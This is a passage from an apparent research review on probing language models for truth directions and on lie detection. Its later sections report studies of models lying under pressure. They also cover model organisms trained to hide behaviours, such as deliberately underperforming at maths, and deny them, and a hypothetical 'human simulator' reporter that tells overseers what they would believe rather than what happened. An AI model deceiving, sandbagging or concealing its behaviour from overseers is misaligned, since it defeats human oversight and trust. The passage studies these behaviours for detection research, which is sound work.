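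Probes of this kind need people to label the statements, which is a weakness if we want to know what the *model* represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels. They started from the idea that truth has a structure few other features share. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so they searched for a direction in activation space that fits this structure.

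Their method, called contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers remove the average difference between the two endings, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". The probe then gives the two texts scores *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

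[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The part before the plus sign is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The part after it penalises a probe that achieves consistency by scoring everything 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and scores of 1 and 0 give no loss. Scores of 0 and 1 also give no loss, so the researchers have to find out afterwards which end of the direction stands for truth.

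Marks and Tegmark again used labels, but with a much simpler probe. They averaged the activations for true statements, averaged those for false statements, and took the line from one average to the other as the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that this direction carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark also steered models along it in the experiment described in the opening section.

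### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's statements were nearly all affirmative, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". A state could separate true statements from false ones by tracking whether the things mentioned belong together, without representing what is claimed about them. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by adding "not". A probe that tracks truth should give a low score to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", while a probe that tracks only whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together should give it a high score.

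The table shows how often their probes were right about scientific facts. Half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50% on them.

| Statements in the test | Statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
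| Negated | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated facts. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about 18% of the time, since it would be wrong whenever it was right about the affirmative version. The actual scores lie between 18% and chance, which suggests that the probes responded to "not" to some extent but mostly to something else. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data helped only a little, although the training data now also included the affirmative version of every fact in the test. Accuracy on negated statements about companies was similar, at 43% to 56% before the extra training and 57% to 63% after it.

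Poulis and colleagues investigated when this happens by training a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then testing it on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but those at layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones.

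The reversal in the earlier layers is what we would expect from a state that tracks whether a city and a country belong together. Such a state has some connection with geography, but it can't represent the fact that Paris is *not* in Australia. By the middle layers the reversal had disappeared, and the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that at layer 7, about 38% of the difference between true and false statements lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and about 10% along one that doesn't. At layer 12 the shares were about 33% each, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share.

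This is good evidence that some models compute something closer to truth as they process a sentence. It doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed in the last nine layers of a model, where the reversal should have ended. They used a different model, more varied statements and nonlinear probes, which can more easily fit accidental features of their training data. Any of these might explain the different results.

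Testing with negated sentences can distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks which words go together, but it does much less to distinguish truth from widely accepted opinion. People who say that Paris is in France would also say that Paris is not in Australia, so a state that tracked their opinions would pass the test.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues' method builds negation into the probe's training, but this does not guarantee that the probe tracks truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's consistency condition perfectly.

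Let *h* be any such property, for example whether the question contains an even number of letters. Set *h* = 1 if the question has the property and *h* = 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe's scores be *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The loss is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0 + 0,

because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it says "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. (The scores of a real probe only approach 0 and 1, so its loss only approaches zero.)

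Farquhar and colleagues also proved that reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions, and only those questions, leaves the loss unchanged. This is because replacing each score *p* with 1 − *p* changes only the sign of the difference inside the first brackets. The proof applies to a corrected version of the loss, which treats high and low scores symmetrically.

The proofs show that such probes exist, not that training would find them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from the activations. The probe that training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether truth was the most prominent feature.

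"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search, a method for training truth probes without labels, on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The model was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one experiment, the word "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The method classified most reviews correctly on the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones, where many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. Two standard ways of finding groups in unlabelled data did the same.

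In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions gave similar results, but only when Alice expressed herself more emphatically. In a third experiment, every prompt described Alice's general outlook, and the probes had to classify texts by topic. Almost half of the probes still learned what Alice would say about texts on companies.

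These experiments separate "true" from "what a character in the text thinks", because the experimenters assigned Alice's opinions independently of the reviews. They don't show that the model lacked a state for the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the positive and negative reviews still formed visible groups within the groups for Alice's opinions. The consistency condition favored neither grouping. Popular opinion also satisfies the condition, since if most people answer "yes" to a question, most people don't answer "no".

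### Statements that are neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) think most truth probes are built on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false, so a probe with only two answers has to classify even statements about places that don't exist as one or the other. The second is that the labels people give to statements match what the model has learned. People know that the city of Bissau is not in Congo, but Bissau might never have appeared in a model's training data. The third is that the model's classification of a statement is found at the final token, which is often just the full stop.

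Their own probe has three possible labels for a statement: true, false and neither. Each label has its own classifier, and a formula turns the classifiers' scores into three probabilities. The probe processes every token, but in training only the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", counts as a possible source of the signal. The final step outputs a set of possible labels that includes the right one at a rate the researchers choose in advance. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the probe is uncertain.

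Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The statements classed as neither true nor false used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They report that common probes didn't give a reliable direction that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. The models' signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and their signal for "neither" was distinct from both.

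This three-way design can separate "true" from "not known to be false", which two-way probes do not distinguish. But every "neither" statement contained unfamiliar names. The extra signal might therefore indicate that the model lacks information about the statement, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest, or only that the statement contains rare strings of letters.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that are familiar but not true of the real world, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". (Bikini Bottom is the setting of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.) These help test a crude version of the "widely asserted" hypothesis, on which a truth direction tracks only how often something appears in text. If it were right, well-known fictional statements would resemble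 true ones more than invented statements do. Instead, in all three subject areas, the activations for fictional statements were further from those for true statements, while those for invented statements were quite close to those for both true and false ones. Differences in spelling patterns didn't explain this well, because fictional statements about the meanings of words had the most unusual spelling but the least distinctive activations.

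So the models' states distinguish claims made in fiction from claims made in factual texts. A more careful version of the hypothesis is that the states track what texts present *as fact*, and it fits these results as well as the hypothesis that they track truth. The closeness of the invented statements gives it some support, because a sentence like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is untrue but reads like a gazetteer entry.

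Dies and colleagues also measured how stable the models' judgements were. They relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. In a parallel test, they gave the models 100 invented or fictional statements before asking whether a true statement was correct. The table gives the share of all true statements in the test that were no longer judged true.

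| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Meanings of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Dies and colleagues describe these changes as retractions of beliefs, and conclude that unfamiliar material destabilises beliefs most. The description fits the prompting test better than the probing test, because retraining a probe doesn't alter the model and so can't change its beliefs. The probing test shows that the boundary between true and false depends heavily on how researchers label the cases in between, at least for statements about the meanings of words. The evidence is weak for statements about cities, because relabelling random numbers as "true" made the probe stop classifying 1.8% of the true statements as true,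 almost as many as relabelling the invented statements did.

A probe that responds to incoherence might also be mistaken for a truth probe on a carelessly chosen test, because every contradiction is false. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for a signal of incoherence in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, with a coherent variant of each ("A square is drawn inside a circle"). The best linear probe separated coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79. Probes that used only the words or the length of the prompt scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

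Lee did not include ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is in Italy", so the experiment can't show whether the model represents impossibility differently from falsehood. It does provide tentative evidence that the model's activations reflect coherence, which gives people who build truth probes another explanation to rule out. The evidence is tentative because every coherent prompt was a control that Lee wrote, and the controls may have had something else in common.

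### One truth direction or several

Suppose a model has a state that represents a statement as true. We might expect the same state to be active for truths about cities, sums and scientific theories. A probe that works on one subject should then work on the others.

Poulis and colleagues tested this with tasks of increasing difficulty. Their middle-layer probes trained on single cities also worked well on negated statements and statements that joined two facts with "and". They worked much less well on counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on counting over two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the lists of five scored 0.82 on them, so information about the right answer was present, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations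 scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

These tasks help separate "true" from "often repeated". Hardly anybody has written that exactly two of those five cities are in Germany, so a direction that worked on such statements would have to track more than how often a sentence is repeated. The failures are less informative, because the model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, and then even a perfect truth direction could not separate the true statements from the false ones.

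In the most impressive case of transfer, a layer 25 probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", achieved an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities. The sums and the city statements share hardly any words, so this counts strongly against the idea that the probe had learned which words go together.

When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?" or something similar, the average rose to 1.0, but there is a simpler explanation than the probes tracking truth. Poulis and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. A probe at that point might read the coming "yes" or "no", which is the same for sums and cities. They did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so this part of the study can't distinguish "true" from "about to be answered yes". The question also changed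 the geometry considerably. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were nearly at right angles.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared directions from three more varied tests: general science questions, school biology, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They computed each direction as the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, using only 50 questions at a time. In two of three small models, the directions were nearly at right angles. The direction from the science questions also separated correct from incorrect answers in similar subjects, but not on TruthfulQA.

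This is one of the few results that bear directly on popular falsehoods. The correct answer to an ordinary science question is usually also the one that well-informed people give most often, but on TruthfulQA the common answer is often wrong. If the science direction tracked what people say, we would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA. However, the two tests also differ in style and in the kinds of wrong answer they include, and the difference in style could also make the direction fail.

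Armstrong and colleagues derived a direction from labelled questions in TruthfulQA itself. It chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, while choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability succeeded 29% to 40% of the time. So the models contained information that separates the truth from popular misconceptions in this test. But the direction might have tracked the cautious tone in which people usually correct a myth.

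### Truth or the likely answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness, safety and social bias find the model's own distribution over answers, not those concepts.

A model can express the same answer in many ways, so Yu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the continuations that give a certain answer. Call this total *m*(*a*) for the answer *a*. Let *h*(*a*) be the average activations at the end of that answer. Their hypothesis is that there is a single direction *w*, the same for all questions, such that for any two answers *a* and *b* to a question,

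*w* · [*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)] > 0 if and only if *m*(*a*) > *m*(*b*).

In other words, an answer lies further along the direction if the model is more likely to give it.

A model is usually more likely to give the correct answer than a wrong one, so a direction that tracks how likely the model is to give an answer can look like a truth direction. To distinguish the two, Yu and colleagues trained one group of probes on questions where the model was much more likely to give the correct answer, and a second group on questions where it was much more likely to give a wrong one. The labels were correct for both groups. They then tested all the probes on the same new questions and compared them with a simple rule that chooses the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. In all twelve combinations of model and test, the first group did better than the rule and the second did worse,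 because the second group had learned to favor answers that the model was unlikely to give.

Yu and colleagues got a more surprising result with probes trained only on pairs of *wrong* answers, with the more probable one labelled as better. On a set of school science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 78% of the time for one model, compared with 50% for the simple rule and 79% for probes whose training had included correct answers. This also weakens the case for Armstrong and colleagues' directions, which beat a similar rule, because a probe can apparently do that without any information about which answers are correct.

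Of these designs, this one best separates "correct" from "likely to be the model's answer", and the evidence suggests that probes track the likely answer. But it doesn't separate the likely answer from what the model *represents* as true. If a model has a false belief about some question, it will probably prefer the wrong answer, and its internal state will represent that answer as true. The probe's training labels follow the facts, so they will conflict with that state. A genuine representation of truth would therefore produce the same reversal. Similarly, a model might represent one wrong answer as more plausible than another, and a probe trained on such pairs could learn a direction for plausibility.

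To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers need cases in which the model is likely to give an answer that it represents as false. The obvious way to produce them is to ask the model to say something false or play a mistaken character. Poulis and colleagues mention a study by Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023) that documented cases in which truth probes disagreed with models' outputs. Such cases are worth examining, although a probe can also disagree with the output because the probe is inaccurate.

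### Steering along truth directions

Pushing a model's activations along a truth direction can make it call a false statement true but, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this doesn't show what the direction stands for. The push would have the same effect whether the direction stood for truth, for what people widely assert, or just for the answer "true".

More varied questions could show whether the direction stands for truth or for the answer "true". Suppose researchers push the model towards treating "Paris is in Italy" as true. If the direction stands for the answer "true", nothing else should change. If it stands for truth, the model should also draw the consequences, and perhaps advise visitors to Paris to learn some Italian. Its answer to whether most people believe that Paris is in Italy should change much less than its answer about where Paris is.

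Yu and colleagues steered one model, Gemma-3-4B, with a vector that pointed from wrong answers to correct ones. The vector strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer on questions where it already had that preference, but where the model preferred a wrong answer, the vector helped that answer more than the correct one. This fits the idea that the vector strengthens whichever preference the model already has. It is hard to explain if the vector simply adds "this is correct" to whatever the model is processing.

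Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, questioned a different assumption, that researchers can steer with the same direction they use as a probe. They built a series of directions ranging from the one that best separates two groups of activations to the plain difference between the groups' averages. They tested each direction for both probing and steering, with steering strengths set to have the same side effects on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models, the best direction for steering was nearer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was. Across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

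A simple case shows why we should expect this. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, both of which are on average one unit higher for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 9. The best linear probe weights each number by the difference in averages divided by the variance, so the weights are 1 and 1/9. It relies mostly on the first number because the second is noisier. But to turn the activations of a typical false statement into those of a typical true one, we have to raise both numbers by the same amount.

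Sadeghi and Becker's result therefore doesn't show that probing and steering find two different contents, since a single representation could have one best direction for reading it and another for changing it. But successfully steering a model along one vector is not automatically evidence about a probe that uses another. In a further test, they steered models towards "unknown" on questions the models had got wrong. The models became 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to decline to answer if their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more likely if they had repeated the same one. This too suggests that the effect of steering depends on how firmly the model already prefers an answer.

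### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), which followed the pair's negative results, proposes four criteria that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria, using linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. The table gives their results. Its last column addresses whether a state that tracked common opinion rather than truth could meet the same criterion.

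| Criterion | What the state must do | Result | Could a state for common opinion do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually match the facts | Strong in large models | Yes, if the facts are uncontroversial |
| Coherence | Fit together logically across related statements | Moderate | Partly |
| Uniformity | Mark truth in the same way across subjects | Achieved with diverse training data | Yes |
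| Use | Help to determine the output | Steering reliably changed behaviour | Yes, since opinions help to predict text |

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support the view that language models can have beliefs, on some standard philosophical accounts of belief. That may be right, especially on accounts that define belief by what a state does. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't offer their criteria as a theory of content. They say explicitly that they are not concerned with reference or with how symbols connect to the world. So a state could meet their criteria without that settling whether its content is that a statement is true or that people accept it.

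Coherence tests have the most potential to separate these two contents, because majority opinion can be incoherent even when each person's opinions are coherent. Suppose that a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. Then most people accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A state that tracked majority opinion would be incoherent in the same way, but one that tracked truth should not be. None of the coherence tests above used cases like this, and the moderate results that Mendozza and Søgaard report could have many other causes.

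### A test set that would separate the candidates

Each of the studies above separates truth from one or two other properties that a probe might track. A better test would independently vary whether a statement is true, whether it is widely asserted, and how the model answers. Four kinds of statement and two instructions would be enough to do this.

| Statement | True? | Widely asserted? | Answer to "Say yes if this is true" | Answer to "Say yes if this is false" |
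|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns show what a model will say if it knows the facts and follows the instruction. Together the statements and instructions make eight groups. If each group has 100 examples, a probe that responds only to truth will match the truth in all 800 cases, but it will match whether the statement is widely asserted in only 400, and whether the answer is "yes" in only 400. Likewise, a probe that responds only to wide assertion, or only to the answer "yes", will match that property in all 800 cases and each of the other two in 400. Researchers should keep the cases in which the model gives an unexpected answer and analyse them separately,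 because the model may be misrepresenting the facts in some of them.

Researchers could train a probe only on the groups where all three properties agree, then test it on the remaining groups to see which property it picked up. They could also train a probe with truth labels on all eight groups and test it on new subjects to see whether the activations contain a signal for truth, even if other signals are more prominent.

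Testing the other rivals requires further variations. Each statement should appear in affirmative and negated forms, to exclude probes that detect words that go together. Half of the prompts, chosen at random, should include a character who agrees with the statement, and the other half one who disagrees. Fictional, invented and impossible statements should form separate groups. Crossing the eight groups with negation and the character's opinion already gives 32 conditions, which is a lot but feasible.

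The "widely asserted" column is difficult to fill in. People often repeat that lightning never strikes twice, but writers often correct them, so a model's training text may contain the correction as often as the myth. For a large model, researchers would have to search the training text and count. It might be easier to train a small model on an artificial world, as in the Othello experiments. A program could generate stories in which most narrators are wrong about certain facts, but later events depend on those facts. Tracking both the narrators' claims and the facts would then help the model predict the text, and researchers would know exactly how often each claim appeared.

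If the model was trained on ordinary text, even this test could not show whether a probe tracks truth or what well-informed people accept. Researchers label statements using their own knowledge, so the labels match informed opinion in every group. To tell the two apart, they would need statements that experts got wrong and whose truth nobody knew when the model was trained, such as predictions about later experiments. The model would also need enough evidence to do better than the experts. A probe that did well on those statements would be much harder to explain as a detector of informed opinion.

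## What lie detectors and honesty evaluations assume

A perfect truth probe would not be a lie detector, because a model that prints a falsehood may take it to be true. Suppose a user wants help playing down poverty, and the model writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was not above 5%. (The real figure was 11.4%.) The model is dishonest only if four things hold:

1. It has an internal state with the content that the rate was above 5%.
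2. That state works as a belief while the model writes its answer.
3. The answer asserts that the rate was not above 5%.
4. The two contents are comparable, so that they really do conflict.

Correlations help most with the first step, where they can locate a state that varies with the facts about poverty. Interventions help with the second. If changing the state changes the model's statements, advice and inferences about poverty, the state functions in some ways like a belief. The third step needs no evidence about activations, since people can read the answer, but they have to judge whether the model is asserting it or, for example, writing dialogue for a character.

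The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose the state's content is that people generally say the rate was above 5%. The model's answer doesn't contradict that, because what people generally say might be wrong. So if a "truth" direction tracks what people widely assert, a model can output a statement that scores low on that direction without asserting anything the model represents as false.

### Asking the model what it believes

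Researchers can avoid using activations by asking a model about the same thing with and without pressure to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* with about 1,500 examples, including the one about poverty. Each example has a proposition whose value can vary, such as whether the rate was above 5%, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to get that value wrong. They also ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model identifies the value each response states or implies, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they count the model as having no belief, and so as not lying.

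The ten models the researchers list from early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. To check the labels, the researchers judged 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

This method handles the fourth step well, because both answers are in words and concern the same proposition. It handles the first two by definition, since Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They acknowledge that people disagree about whether models believe things in the human sense. The test needs no theory of content for activations, but it can't show that any internal state conflicts with the answer. The test would count a model as lying even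 if it only had one habit for neutral questions and another for pressured ones. The indirect questions make this less likely but don't rule it out, and the admissions are more output from the same model.

The method can also miss lies. If developers train a model to deny something whenever anyone asks, its neutral answers will match its pressured ones and it will pass as honest. One of the benchmark's six categories has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in these cases privately supplies the facts, so the evaluation assumes that the model believes those facts.

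The scores also depend on how inconsistent answers are treated. Suppose two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs under pressure, but the first has consistent beliefs in 60% of the examples and the second in 90%. They lie in 30% and 45% of the examples, so the second looks less honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, and that models trained with more computation had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60), though some of that correlation may come from the scoring. They also calculated lying rates without the inconsistent cases, which seems a fairer way to compare models.

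### The human simulator

Neutral questions are less useful when a model can work out things that its questioners can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somehow, so its internal states should contain information that the picture leaves out.

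The researchers consider adding a "reporter", which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal states. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer, hoping that it would also answer honestly when they don't. But training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's states imply about the diamond and puts that into words.
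- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

Suppose people judge all 1,000 training cases correctly. Both reporters then get every case right. In 100 later cases with tampering that nobody can see, the direct translator reports the theft every time and the human simulator never does. If people had misjudged a few training cases, the human simulator would have scored better in training than the direct translator, just as matching the raters' false beliefs did in the earlier fine-tuning example.

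This problem is separate from what the predictor's states represent. Even if we had a complete theory of content and knew that one of those states represents the tampering, the reporter might still ignore it. A lie detector trained on human labels has the same weakness, since it could learn what the labellers would think of an answer. In the previous section's experiments with the character Alice, some probes learned somebody's opinion instead of the right answer, even though they were trained without labels.

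Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject one if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for telling a human simulator from an honest reporter. A human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning, so developers could penalise a reporter whose activations help another model predict what people will believe. One difficulty is that people are usually right about simple cases, so an honest reporter's activations would also help predict their beliefs.

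The problem also affects whether the contents of an AI's internal states can be compared with the contents of a person's thoughts. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In one example, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI only tracks what is at each point in space. A translator can search those points for the diamond and pick the description that matches its location. It is much less obvious how a translator would handle "the user would object to this plan".

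### Prompted lies and trained lies

Researchers need examples of lies to test a lie detector, and for each one they need a reason to think the model believes the opposite. Cooney and colleagues used two kinds of example, one of which was prompted lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then instructed it to lie about them, using 64 different lying prompts in the main test. They treated the model's earlier correct answer as evidence of what it believed, as the MASK benchmark does, but noted that a prompt to play a role might make the model sincerely adopt the false belief.

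For trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman, or a man. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at maths in English. To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under those instructions, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the original model on the responses with the instructions removed. The organisms mention the behaviour in their written reasoning (the chain of thought) but deny it in their answers.

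The researchers verified belief in two ways. First, they discarded responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the organisms on written reasoning, so that reasoning might just be a habit. They therefore also tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. For example, one organism translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form "je suis allée". The organisms based on the two Qwen versions assumed the trained gender in 60% and 78% of such cases. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

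This is good evidence for the second step of a dishonesty verdict, since a single reflex wouldn't produce the right behaviour in such varied tasks. It is weaker evidence about the state's content, because "the user is a woman" and "write as if the user is a woman" would both lead to "allée". An organism with only the second state could deny knowing the user's gender without contradicting anything it represents.

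The study compared four detectors. One is another language model, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought and judges whether the organism lied. The "Apollo" probe, trained on examples in which a model was told to be honest or deceptive, reads activations while the model answers. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied. The fourth detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer. In tests on prompted lies across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

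The next table gives median results for the last three detectors on prompted and trained lies. The two groups in balanced accuracy are lies and honest answers. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
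| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only the responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and this selection favored the judge.

Part of the fall for the Apollo probe comes from its threshold. With an AUROC of 0.75, the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, and that threshold hardly separated the trained lies from the honest answers. (Thresholds have caused trouble before. When Cooney and colleagues corrected one in the published code for the original Apollo probe, the share of lies it caught fell from at least 96% to 73%.)

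They also tested whether training caused the poor results. When they produced the gender behaviour with instructions instead of training, the Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop in accuracy. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly even with instructions, which suggests they don't generalise to this kind of lie at all.

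None of this shows whether the organisms lack a state that represents their denials as false, or have one that the detectors miss. It is also unclear how many of the detectors' apparent errors are real. Suppose an organism gives 100 false denials, all labelled as lies, but gives 20 of them by reflex, without believing they are false. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80 and no honest answers, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.90. A detector that flagged every trained falsehood, whatever the model believed, and no honest answers would score 1.0, despite being the worse lie detector. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

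### Probes that reverse and judges that guess

EleutherAI, an AI research group, entered a month-long lie-detection competition in July 2026 and afterwards tested its probes on a much wider collection of deceptive and honest answers. Each of its five linear probes worked very well on some sets of examples but gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one other set.

A reversal is more informative than a fall to chance because it shows that the probe is still responding to some difference between the lies and the honest answers. What it detects can't be dishonesty, because it is now associated with honest answers. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that the probes pick up real signals associated with lying in particular settings, and that the role of those signals changes from one setting to another. This leaves open whether the models also have a more general state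 for lying that these probes missed.

The group did nearly as well without activations. Its best detector of this kind had a small language model answer the question itself and then judge the suspect model's answer. This detector's average AUROC on the competition's validation data was 0.926, compared with 0.945 when the group added information from inside the suspect model.

A further experiment helps explain this success. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that a suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie in the first group and true in the second, so judges could not use its wording to tell the groups apart. Three judges achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether one judge could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82.

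The judges apparently used their own knowledge as a guide to the suspect's. This often works because models learn from much of the same text, but it is related to the human simulator problem. Such a judge reports what a model like itself would know, so it will be wrong about a suspect with different knowledge. Its verdict can correlate well with lying without depending on any state of the suspect.

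EleutherAI also objects that the competition, like Cooney and colleagues, defined lying without requiring that the speaker intend someone else to believe the statement. Under the competition's definition, an answer can count as a lie even if it says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Ren and colleagues include intention in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios instead of testing for it in the model.

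### Misleading statements that are not false

A speaker can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness called Bronston. When a lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

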